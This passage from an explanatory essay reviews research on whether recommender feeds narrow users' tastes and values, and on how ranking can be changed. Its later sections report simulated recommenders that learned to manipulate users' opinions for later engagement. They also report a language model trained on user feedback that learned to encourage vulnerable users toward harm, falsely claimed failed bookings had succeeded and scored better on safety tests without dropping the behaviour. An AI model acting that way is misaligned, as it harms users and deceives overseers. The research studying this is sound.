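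*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* found evidence of the opposite effect on Netflix. It uses a statistical model of viewers' behaviour, checked against a randomised experiment, to estimate the effect of replacing Netflix's recommender with a simpler one. Recommending by popularity would cut engagement by 12%, and matrix factorisation, an older personalisation method, would cut it by 4%. Both would also reduce the diversity of what people watch. So the same broad technique seems to have narrowed individual listening on one service and widened viewing on another. The two studies differ in their products, comparison systems and methods, and there is no reason to expect all recommenders to have the same effect.

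Researchers call it a "diversity paradox" when the range of choices widens for individuals but narrows across the population. Barlacchi and colleagues looked for this in a simulation built on the purchase histories of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of Last.fm, a music site. For two simulated years, each person chose items either from a recommender's list of twenty or on their own. The researchers varied the probability of using the list, which they call the adoption rate, from 0 to 1, and retrained the recommender every month on the resulting choices. They repeated this with eight recommendation algorithms.

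At the end of the two years, people who relied more on recommendations mostly spread their consumption more evenly, clearly on Last.fm but only slightly on Amazon. For the population as a whole, purchases on Amazon became more concentrated. With one algorithm, the Gini coefficient across all products rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. Raising that algorithm's adoption from 20% to 80% increased purchases of coffee, the most popular item, by 36% and reduced purchases of electrical outlets by 86%. Last.fm's totals changed much less. Some of the individual gains there came from people spreading their listening more evenly over artists they already knew, rather than finding new ones.

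Barlacchi and colleagues then tracked each simulated population over time and found that individual diversity fell steadily at every adoption rate. They conclude that the widening is an illusion and that the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume.

That conclusion goes further than the simulation allows. Simulated people with an adoption rate of zero, who never used a recommendation, also narrowed at a similar pace. This may be because 40% of the options they consider on their own come from the things they have consumed most. Repeat purchases also accumulate over two years, which makes the counts more uneven. Comparing adoption rates isolates the recommender's role, and higher rates generally went with more individual diversity. Someone who tracked Maya's range for two years without a comparison group could make the same mistake.

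### What logs, simulations and test accounts miss

Platforms have enormous logs of behaviour, but a user's log may be narrow because her interests already were. Akpinar, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, give the example of an Instagram user who watches only dog videos even when the app suggests others. Her feed would score badly on any measure of diversity, although the algorithm has given her what she wants. De Pasquale and colleagues add that people's recorded reactions may reflect public opinion more than their own preferences, so users can also look more alike in the logs than they are.

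Akpinar and colleagues propose changing the inputs and observing how the recommendations change. One of their measures, which they take from earlier work, is reachability:

reachability of item k = max over w in W of P(the system recommends k, given history w)

W is the set of histories that differ from the user's real one in at most a fixed number of ratings. Suppose an auditor looks for the ten changes to Maya's ratings that are most likely to bring folk back into her recommendations. If even the best ten give her only a 1% chance of seeing any, the system has largely cut her off from folk. If they give her a 60% chance, she could get folk back with modest effort, at least if she knew which ratings to change. A second proposed measure, stability, is the largest change in one person's recommendations that an auditor can cause by altering a limited number of other people's data. If changing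 a few strangers' data can transform Maya's playlist, she has little control over it.

These measures separate the algorithm's effects from the user's taste, and reachability is directly relevant to whether someone could have reversed a change. However, they describe only one round of recommendations and don't measure how a year of them affects a person. Auditors also need to query the system with altered histories and sometimes retrain it, which usually requires the platform's cooperation or a legal right of access.

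Simulations avoid confounding because researchers can run the same population with and without a recommender. But the results depend on how researchers assume users respond to recommendations, so a simulation is most useful for working out what would follow from a response measured in real people.

Another method uses automated test accounts, or sock puppets. An auditor can create two identical accounts, have one watch cooking videos and the other football, and attribute any difference in their recommendations to the algorithm. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) review conflicting studies of this kind on YouTube in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. Haroon and colleagues ran 100,000 accounts and argued that YouTube directs right-wing users to extreme content. Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave their accounts the histories of real users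 and found that an extremist past quickly stopped affecting recommendations once the account switched to moderate videos. Both can be right, since the result depends on how the account behaves, and real people choose in ways a script doesn't reproduce. Test accounts can provide evidence about what users are exposed to, but not about changes in what users value, because the accounts have no values of their own.

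### What happened when researchers changed people's feeds

Randomised experiments address confounding by assigning users to one of two feeds at random. The two groups start with similar tastes on average, so a later difference between them is probably an effect of the feed.

During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the normal algorithmic feed to one that showed the newest posts first for three months. People in the chronological group spent much less time on the platforms. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, summarises the results for Facebook. Sources that shared the user's politics supplied 48.1% of what the chronological group saw, compared with 53.7% in the algorithmic group. The share from the other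 side's sources also fell, from 20.7% to 18.7%, so more of the chronological feed came from the middle. It also contained over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources and almost half as much uncivil content. The switch did not significantly change people's political knowledge, how far apart they were on the issues, or their affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other.

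A companion study on Facebook, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced what people saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third for about three months. None of eight measures of attitudes changed detectably. Content that was neither like-minded nor opposed replaced most of the missing posts, so even this large change in exposure didn't lead people to see much more from the other side.

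These results do not prove that the feeds have no effect. As Iyer notes, three months may be too short, and people with chronological feeds still saw posts that their friends had found through algorithmic ones. They also spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, which have their own recommenders. Opposite changes can also average to zero, for example if a quarter of users became interested in fewer subjects and another quarter in more.

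Liu and colleagues studied a much shorter period under more controlled conditions. They built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations, up to four times. A balanced system offered two videos from each side, and a slanted system offered three from the same side as the previous video and one from the other. The average session lasted 23 minutes. Participants answered questions about their views a week before the session and again right after it.

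Compared with the balanced system, the slanted system raised the share of liberal videos that liberal participants chose by 6 percentage points and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives. Random clicking would have produced a shift of about 12 points, because the two systems offered different mixes of videos. Viewing records would therefore have shown people becoming more one-sided, even though much or all of the change came from what they were offered.

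Participants' attitudes barely changed. Liu and colleagues scored views on a scale from 0 to 1, and the experiments were large enough to detect changes of 0.02 to 0.04. Nearly all the effects of the slanted system were too small to distinguish from zero. The exceptions were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 in two groups in one of the minimum-wage experiments. The fourth experiment assigned people a sequence of increasingly extreme videos, to imitate the "rabbit hole" that critics describe, and it also had little effect. These results make it unlikely that one evening on YouTube changes most people's politics. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects over months or years, or on a small number of susceptible people.

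The X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues is the most informative for anyone planning a remedy, because it tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off. In the summer of 2023, X users in the United States could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the two for about seven weeks, regardless of which they had used before, and 4,965 people finished the study.

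Among people who started with the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more conservative in their policy priorities and in their views on the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. On an index of all the policy and news questions, the effect was 0.12 standard deviations, about enough to move a person from the median to the 55th percentile. Among people who started with the algorithm, switching it off had no detectable effect on the same index. That estimate is fairly precise because this group was about three times as large. Neither change affected which party people identified with or their affective polarisation.

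Nobody in the experiment had the algorithm switched both on and off, so the results don't show whether switching it off undoes the effects of switching it on. Most of the people who lost the algorithm had probably used it since before the study began. They might have differed from those who gained it in ways the researchers couldn't observe, such as how much control they like to have over their feeds, although reweighting the groups to match in age, education and similar traits didn't remove the asymmetry between the effects of switching it on and off. The algorithm may also never have changed their views much.

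Gauthier and colleagues favour an explanation based on whom people follow. Of the users who stayed on the chronological feed, 8.0% followed at least one conservative account in the researchers' data, compared with 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm. Following an account puts its posts in the chronological feed too. After the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher for people who had been assigned to the algorithm than for people who hadn't. People still follow these accounts after switching the algorithm off, so it continues to partly shape what they see.

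If that is right, an auditor who turns off personalisation for long-standing users and sees no change can't conclude that personalisation never changed them. For the same reason, giving Maya an unpersonalised feed might do little as a remedy unless the service also helped her review the artists she follows and the playlists she has saved.

### How long a study of values would have to run

These field experiments don't show whether feeds narrow people's values, because they didn't measure how many things people care about or how finely they distinguish between them. Attitudes among X users became more conservative, but a population's attitudes can shift in one direction without becoming less varied. Gauthier and colleagues came closest to measuring values when they asked people to rank policy areas by priority. Priorities are closer to values than party loyalty is, and they changed within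 weeks, so it is plausible that feeds can affect what people care about. But a person who now ranks immigration above health care may still care about health care.

The studies that found no change are also weak evidence against value narrowing, because party identity in a presidential election year is one of the hardest things about a person to change. Tastes in music, hobbies or news subjects are probably easier to change, but the Spotify and Netflix studies of such tastes recorded only consumption.

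Existing experiments are also short for this purpose. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, re-ranked posts on X for ten days. A newer comparison of three ranking methods lasted two months, with weekly surveys (Northwestern University, 2026). If values narrow gradually, the effect after a few weeks would be tiny. Suppose a feed steadily reduces the range of people's concerns by 0.05 standard deviations a year. By a common rule of thumb, a study needs about 16/e² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of e standard deviations.

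| Length of study | Difference by the end (standard deviations) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 0.007 | about 350,000 |
| 1 year | 0.05 | 6,400 |
| 2 years | 0.10 | 1,600 |

For comparison, Iyer reports that 193,880 people took part in one of Meta's 2020 experiments, of the more than 14 million the company invited. A seven-week study would need several times as many participants, while a two-year study would need few enough that a university with a good survey budget could run it, if it could keep them. But in the X experiment, more than a fifth of people dropped out within seven weeks, and the results of a long study would be misleading if the people whose interests had narrowed most were especially likely or unlikely to leave.

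Platforms can run long comparisons more easily with a holdout group, a small random set of users who keep the old ranking for months or years while everyone else gets the new one. Small effects then have time to accumulate, and the platform can compare the groups at any point. But this measures only the difference between the two rankings, so if both narrow people equally, the groups will look the same. To measure the effect of personalisation itself, the platform needs to give some of the holdout group a feed ordered without a profile of the user.

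A holdout should also include new users from their first day, since the X results suggest that much of the effect may come early and persist. Even then, the comparison will tend to understate the effect because both groups share a platform. Creators make what ranks well for the majority, and people in the holdout see what their friends pass on. Detecting a loss of variety across a whole population would require different rankings in separate communities or countries.

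One year is a reasonable minimum for a study of values, so that holidays, exams and marathon training affect both groups alike, but two years would be much better. Researchers independent of the platform would ask participants at the start, at intervals and at the end to divide 100 points among the things they care about, and to explain their answers in their own words. The researchers could calculate an entropy for each person from the points, and the explanations may reveal a loss of subtlety that entropy doesn't measure. Afterwards, both groups would use the same unpersonalised feed for a few months, with their old follows and playlists set aside. If the groups still differed in range after those months, both in what people said and in what they chose, that would be much stronger evidence of narrower values than anything researchers have published on these feeds.

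## Changing what the ranking rewards

A platform that finds its feed is narrowing people's interests can start by changing the score it uses to rank posts. Most large feeds, like X's, calculate this score as a weighted sum of predicted responses. Engineers can reduce the weights on clicks and viewing time, or add predictions of something closer to what people value. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes platforms that have tried both. It draws on a one-day workshop for 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms, and on published and leaked company documents. In one case it describes, from 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts higher.

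### What one extra term does to the score

For a user u and an item i, the score is

score(u, i) = w₁·p₁(u, i) + w₂·p₂(u, i) + … + wₙ·pₙ(u, i)

Each p is the predicted probability of one response, and each w is its weight. Real systems often add hundreds of other terms and adjustments.

Suppose a user has a 0.6 probability of watching post A to the end, 0.1 of liking it and 0.2 of saying in a survey that it was worth their time. For post B, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.7. If watching and liking each have a weight of 1 and the survey answer has a weight of w, post A scores 0.7 + 0.2w and post B scores 0.5 + 0.7w.

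| Weight on the survey answer | Score of A | Score of B | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | A |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.64 | A |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.78 | tie |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.20 | B |

Post B ranks first only when the weight exceeds 0.4. A platform that gave survey answers a weight of 0.2 could truthfully say that it ranks by them and still show this user A first. An auditor therefore needs to know the weights, and ideally how often the survey answers change the order of the feed.

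### Asking whether an item was worth the time

A music service can't tell from the length of a session how much of it the listener wanted, but it can ask her. Facebook has asked users whether a post was worth their time, and YouTube asks viewers to rate videos. Platforms usually ask a small random sample of users about a small random sample of items.

Since hardly anyone answers a survey about any particular item, the platform trains a model on the answers it has to predict everyone else's. The model uses features of the item, the user and the user's past engagement. Its predictions are weak. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with people's actual answers. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using such surveys.

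A weak model makes the survey term less influential than the example suggests. Suppose half of all answers are "yes" and the model is well calibrated, so that 60% of people say yes when it predicts 60%. If its predictions have a correlation of 0.2 with the answers, about two-thirds of them would fall between 0.4 and 0.6. The model might give post A 0.45 and post B 0.55, instead of 0.2 and 0.7. For B to overtake A, the platform would have to collect many more answers to improve the model, or give a predicted "yes" more than twice the weight of a completed view.

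Random sampling makes surveys harder to game than likes or reports, because an organised group cannot volunteer its answers. The platform can influence the results more easily through its choice of wording, since people answer "Do you like this post?" differently from "Is this post good for the world?" Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the second question because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Workshop participants noted that a firm can try out wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a change it already wanted to make. Creators could presumably also learn which features of a post lead the model to predict a good answer, and copy them.

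The public evidence that surveys improve a feed is encouraging but limited. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey to its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms said privately that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of such a correlation.

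Surveys about single items are also bad at detecting a loss of range. In December, Maya may honestly answer that each techno track was worth her time, and the platform can't tell from the sum of those answers that she has stopped hearing folk. A question about the whole feed can detect this better. In 2023, YouTube asked people what had been wrong with their homepage that day, and one of the options was "Too few videos from new topics/channels". An answer like that can't go straight into a video's score, because it isn't about any one video, but a platform can use it to compare two versions of a ranking. The comparison would need very large groups, since the platforms that track general satisfaction report that most ranking changes affect it too little to detect.

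### When stated preferences favour one's own side

Platforms can also ask people what they would like to see, in a survey or through buttons such as "see less like this". Few people press the buttons, but a model can learn from those who do. When Facebook added a prediction of dislike to its ranking, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and the prevalence of viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%. Buttons are easier to manipulate than surveys, because a group can agree to report or hide an opponent's posts. Some platforms limit how much such signals count, or have explored giving each user a trust score.

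In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested how well Twitter's engagement ranking matched what people said they wanted. In February 2023, they had 806 users install a browser extension that saved the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. They also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each user followed, mixed the two sets, and asked users about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

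People rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the newest ones, although Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made users spend more time on the site. They rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's tweets were also angrier (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostile towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24), and reading them left people feeling worse about those opponents. People's choices of whom to follow can't fully explain the difference, because the comparison feed came from accounts they had chosen to follow.

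The researchers then built a third feed for each reader from the same roughly twenty tweets. They scored a tweet 1 if the reader wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the algorithm's. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents, and almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed.

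This is a serious drawback for anyone trying to prevent narrowing. A feed ranked by stated preferences can satisfy people more while showing them fewer views they disagree with. The preference for one's own side would also be hard to dismiss as a lapse of self-control, since people expressed it when they stopped to think. The same bias may not extend to other kinds of groups. Milli and colleagues cite a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues in which ranking by stated preferences reduced the share of content from people of the user's own race or religion.

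The third feed was an exploratory analysis and could draw on only twenty tweets, half of which an engagement algorithm had picked. People might welcome civil posts from the other side if there were any to choose from. Many tweets had the same score, and the researchers found a partial remedy in breaking these ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, instead of at random. Hostile content then fell sharply, and the share from the reader's own side did not rise. This change relied on a judgment about the content itself, which did not come from people's preferences.

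### Rating the content itself

A quality rating belongs to an item and is the same for every viewer. Google pays people to rate search results against written guidelines, LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice, and Facebook has looked at how much traffic a website attracts on its own. A platform only has to extend the raters' judgments to items they haven't seen, usually with a classifier, and doesn't need to predict what each user would have answered. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (2024) used classifiers of this kind to move constructive and curious comments up, and readers found the discussion more respectful, trustworthy and interesting.

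Classifiers can reward the wrong thing even before anyone tries to game them. Researchers planned to rank posts by the nuance score from Perspective, a widely used set of text classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit, but found that it mostly measured comment length, so writers could have raised their scores by padding. Quality ratings also apply one standard to everybody. That may help against clickbait, but a platform that gave the ratings a lot of weight could steer millions of people towards the same approved material, making the population less varied even if each person saw better posts.

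The ten-day experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues tested a rating of political hostility. It built on *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023), which turned social scientists' measures of antidemocratic attitudes into a rule for scoring posts. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship, and flagged those that expressed at least four. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of the average participant's feed.

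After three days without any changes, a browser extension moved flagged hostile posts far down one group's feeds for a week, which cut the group's exposure to them by 91% compared with a control group. In a parallel experiment, it added flagged posts to people's feeds. In all, 1,256 people completed the study. Participants who saw fewer flagged posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Both estimates are rough, and the 95% confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. People who saw fewer flagged posts also reported less anger and sadness while using the feed, but this difference had disappeared by the time they were surveyed after the experiment.

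Piccardi and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments found little effect because they changed whose posts people saw, or the order in which posts appeared, without distinguishing argument from demagoguery. Their result fits this explanation. They detected no change in time spent, likes or reposts, though they note that a larger study might have detected small changes.

### Approval across opposed groups

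Bridging-based ranking favours items that people on both sides of a divide approve of. A platform can usually identify these items without surveying users, by grouping people according to their past reactions and looking for items liked by groups that normally disagree. X uses this method to select the notes that correct misleading posts. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments that drew engagement from a politically diverse audience tended to be much higher quality than those that appealed to one side.

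When nobody has reacted to a post yet, the system has to predict approval. In one design, a language model rates from 1 to 5 how valuable, interesting and engaging the average Democrat and the average Republican would find the post. The post's score is the lower of the two ratings, and it qualifies if that score is at least 3, so a post rated 5 for one side and 2 for the other fails. An organised group could try to game a system based on real reactions by running accounts that pose as members of the other side. To game a system based on predictions, writers only have to produce posts that the model overrates.

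In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues tested this design and four others. They recruited people who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a desktop computer and randomly assigned them to normal ranking or one of the five designs. A browser extension applied the designs from September or October 2024 to early 2025. The main sample was the 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week.

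| Alternative ranking | What it did | Effect on hostility between parties |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and moved down insults, identity attacks and moral outrage | Fell by 0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | Not significant |
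| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones predicted to appeal to both parties | Not significant |
| Add News | Added news from 95 credible sources of varied politics, matched to the user's interests | Fell by 0.044 standard deviations |

Taken together, the five rankings reduced hostility by 0.027 standard deviations, about enough to move a person from the median to the 51st percentile. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own party. Trust in people in general rose slightly. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other side or support for political violence.

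Small effects were to be expected, since the workshop participants had estimated that ranking changes usually shift broad attitudes by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. The extension didn't reach people's phones, where most social media use takes place, and creators had no reason to write differently for a few thousand users. A change by the platform itself could have more effect. The estimates are less reliable because only 3,739 of the 17,095 people who installed the extension completed the final survey, although the researchers found no sign that dropping out distorted the comparison.

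The experiment provides weak support for bridging in the strict sense. Of the five rankings, only Diverse Approval selected posts by predicted appeal to both parties, and its effect on hostility wasn't statistically significant. No one had systematically checked the language model's ratings against the views of real Democrats and Republicans. The clearest results came from combining constructive language with less outrage, and from adding news. But all five estimates were in the same direction, and each group had only about 1,400 people, so the study can't establish that one ranking works better than another.

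The new feeds made people's experiences on the platforms worse overall, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index of good and bad experiences, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic ranking reduced hostility without a significant fall in this index, which makes it the most promising of the five. Averaged over all five rankings, daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit and rose by 19 seconds on X. So the existing ranking on X, at least, probably did not maximize the time people spent there.

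Like the earlier feed experiments, these did not measure the range of things people cared about. Bridging could reduce that range if a platform applied it outside politics, because scoring items by the lower of two groups' ratings penalises anything that one group loves and the other finds dull. For example, a service that ranked music by joint approval from techno and folk fans would probably play Maya a lot of pop that both groups find pleasant.

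### Letting people choose the values

Platforms could also ask people which values their feed should serve. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a system by Kolluri and colleagues that lets users re-rank their feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness. Language models rate each post on each value, and a post's score can then be a weighted sum of those ratings, like the engagement score but with weights the user sets. Because the ratings describe the posts themselves, the system doesn't have to predict how anyone would answer a survey, but it still needs a default for people who never choose. Writers could game the system by learning which phrases the language model rates highly for wisdom.

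If Maya had given weight to discovery in January, the service would have kept offering her unfamiliar music in June, whatever she clicked on. Chosen values help against drift because they don't change each time behaviour does. But they also stay the same when people's priorities change, so the service would have to ask again from time to time.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied how people weigh such values. They surveyed Americans aged 18 to 24 and compared the news they said they wanted with the posts they engaged with in a mock feed. Of the 38 people who met the other conditions, 34 showed a gap, typically wanting reliable news but engaging with posts from unreliable sources. Twenty of them then took part in interviews and put together a news feed for an imaginary person, a method meant to discourage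 them from showing off their own taste.

The participants judged these feeds more satisfying than one built to maximise engagement, and the feeds drew on more reliable sources. Participants prioritised trustworthiness and diversity but also included posts the imaginary person would find fun or relevant. The study suggests that people can make such trade-offs when asked. It can't show how common the gap is, because it was small and left out people without one. People may also be more high-minded about a stranger's feed than about their own.

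The values also need definitions. Edelman and colleagues argue that a value written as plain text gives a language model no account of what the value is or why it matters, so slogans can take its place. A feed told to favour "diversity" might vary the creators, the subjects or the opinions, and only some of these would protect the range of things a person values. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2023) compiled a long list of values from earlier lists and a workshop whose participants almost all lived in the United States. Such values can conflict. They ask whether a platform should refuse to show dieting videos to someone who asks for them but appears to have an eating disorder. Respecting the person's choice would mean showing the videos, while protecting their health would mean withholding them.

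### What platforms use now

Engagement still dominates the ranking on X, and *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* says much the same of social media in general. YouTube, Facebook and Instagram have said that they also predict survey answers. They use these predictions alongside engagement signals, not in place of them, and outsiders don't know how much weight the predictions get. The European Commission wants a more drastic change at TikTok, which it thinks should stop using viewing time as a signal.

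The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), a report by a working group of researchers and practitioners, urges platforms to design for what people prefer or aspire to over the long term. It argues that platforms can learn this only from data other than engagement, such as surveys and users' stated preferences. It also calls for detailed disclosure of how feeds work, better choices and defaults for users, and assessments of long-term impact. Disclosure matters most for checking the other measures, because a survey term whose weight is unknown could affect the ranking a great deal or not at all.

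A platform can undo improvements to its ranking if it judges changes by short-term tests. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the weights in the ranking from the measures a company uses to decide whether to launch a change, typically clicks and views over one or two weeks. When YouTube reduced the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks. It had recovered by three months, and then rose above the watch time of users who still had the old ranking. Facebook removed many quality terms from the feed ranking for a random group of users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years. In both cases, a two-week test would have favoured the worse feed. A firm that adds a survey term to its ranking but still chooses between versions based on two weeks of clicks will tend to reduce that term's weight again, so an auditor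 should examine the launch criteria as well as the weights.

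## Removing the system's incentive to steer users

A recommender system that is rewarded for honest survey answers instead of clicks can still gain by changing its users, because it influences the people who answer. Suppose a music service asks Maya every month to rate her playlists from 0 to 1 and uses her rating as the system's reward. A varied mix would get a rating of 0.6 every month and leave her taste unchanged. Techno would get 0.5 in the first month, then 0.9 every month after that because it would shift her taste.

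| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| Y, if Maya's taste had not shifted | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

A myopic system compares only this month's ratings, so it plays X every time and collects 1.8. A system that plans over all three months plays Y and collects 2.3. Maya rates both honestly, so a better survey would not change the outcome.

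One remedy is to subtract a penalty for the shift in Maya's taste. In each of months 2 and 3, Y earns 0.4 more than it would have if her taste had stayed the same. If the designer weights this difference by w, Y's total falls to 2.3 − 0.8w. The planning system goes back to X once w exceeds 0.625, but a smaller penalty doesn't change what she hears.

Making the system myopic also restores X, but only because Y earns less than X in the first month. If Y earned 0.65 that month, the myopic system would play Y instead and Maya's taste would still shift, so myopia does not prevent accidental drift.

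### Simulated systems that learned to steer

Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term "user tampering" for a recommender changing people's opinions to get more engagement later. Their formal definition compares a system trained in the actual setting with one trained in an imaginary world where recommendations have no effect on what people want next. If the two systems would ever make different recommendations in the same situation, the first exploits user tampering. Researchers can train both in a simulator, but a platform can't train the second on real users because they aren't immune to influence.

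Their simulated system recommended 30 political articles in a row to one of five kinds of user, picking each article from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on each of the other two kinds. Seeing articles from the opposing side made the user more likely to click on their own side's articles later, up to a 75% chance.

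With left-wing users, the system spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half it went back to left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and followed the same pattern with users unlike any in its training data. Centrists didn't react to opposing articles in this way, and the system just showed them articles they liked.

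Tampering earned rewards similar to those of a crude rule that picked the first ten articles at random and then stuck with whichever source had done best. But training converged on tampering every time Kasirzadeh and Evans repeated it. A platform might therefore lose little engagement by giving up tampering, yet ordinary training might not find the harmless alternative.

Language models trained on user feedback have learned comparable tactics. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as taking drugs. The model learned to encourage users to give in if they would reward it for doing so, even when they made up only 2% of the total, and gave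 the rest proper advice. It identified the users to encourage from hints in their background, such as signs that they depended on the chatbot. In another setting, the model learned to claim that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed.

The obvious countermeasures worked poorly. When Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into the training, the harmful behaviour fell only a little, but the model scored better on safety tests, which could give its developer false confidence. Using other language models to filter out problematic conversations helped more, though it sometimes led the model to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

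A ranking algorithm can't use a chatbot's tactics, but it could also target a small share of users. Suppose a recommender shifts the tastes of 2% of its users by 0.4 each on some scale and doesn't change anyone else's. The average shift across all users is 0.008, so an auditor who looked only at averages would probably miss the targeting.

All of these people were simulated, so this is good evidence that training finds such strategies when they increase the system's reward, but weak evidence of how often they would do so on real feeds. Newer work doesn't settle that question, because the platform tests published in 2025 didn't measure tastes and the 2026 chatbot experiment on moral judgements tested deliberate persuasion.

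### Keeping the system myopic

Designers can make a reinforcement learning system myopic by setting its discount factor, γ, to zero. The reward from one month ahead counts γ times as much as today's, the reward from two months ahead γ² times as much, and so on. In Maya's case, γ would have to be very low to protect her. Y beats X whenever

0.5 + 0.9γ + 0.9γ² > 0.6 + 0.6γ + 0.6γ²

which happens once γ is above about 0.26. A system that counts next month's rating at a third of its value still steers her towards techno.

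Even a discount factor of zero doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour. Krueger and colleagues devised a small test in which a learner repeatedly plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the learner half a point now but adds a full point to the next round, so a myopic learner should never cooperate. A simple learner passed the test. But Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs with a discount factor of zero. It usually repeated its last move, so its cooperative rounds tended to follow other cooperative rounds and score higher. It therefore credited the present move with a benefit that came from the previous one.

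Outer-loop tuning, which keeps replacing the weakest learners with copies of the strongest, brought the incentive back more often. With large populations and frequent replacement, learners often cooperated even though the reward and discount factor had not changed. A second test, in which the learner had to forecast two random numbers, gave the same result. A bad forecast of one number made the other easier to predict in the next round. Learners trained in the ordinary way did not exploit this, but those trained with an outer loop often did.

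The effect may also appear late in development. In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news feed, the outer loop increased the drift in users' interests among systems whose predictions were more than 60% accurate, but reduced it among less accurate systems. An auditor who tested an early prototype could therefore pass a design that would fail once its predictions became more accurate.

Myopia has a drawback for users too, because a myopic system can't plan for their benefit. Maya might come to love a difficult folk album after several listens, but a system that counts only today's rating would never start her on it. Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest a compromise where the part of the recommender that represents the user doesn't plan, while the parts that represent creators or society do. This would keep some of the benefits of planning, but it might not remove the incentive to steer users, because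 a component that plans to grow techno artists' audiences also does better if it turns Maya into a techno fan.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping to counter the incentive that an outer loop brings back. This method trains several learners on separate copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy after every step. If a learner gives up reward now to change a group of users, another learner gets the later benefit. In Maya's case, the system that plays Y in month 1 earns 0.1 less than one that plays X. The system that takes over in month 2 can then earn 0.9, so playing Y no longer gives the first system an advantage in the outer loop.

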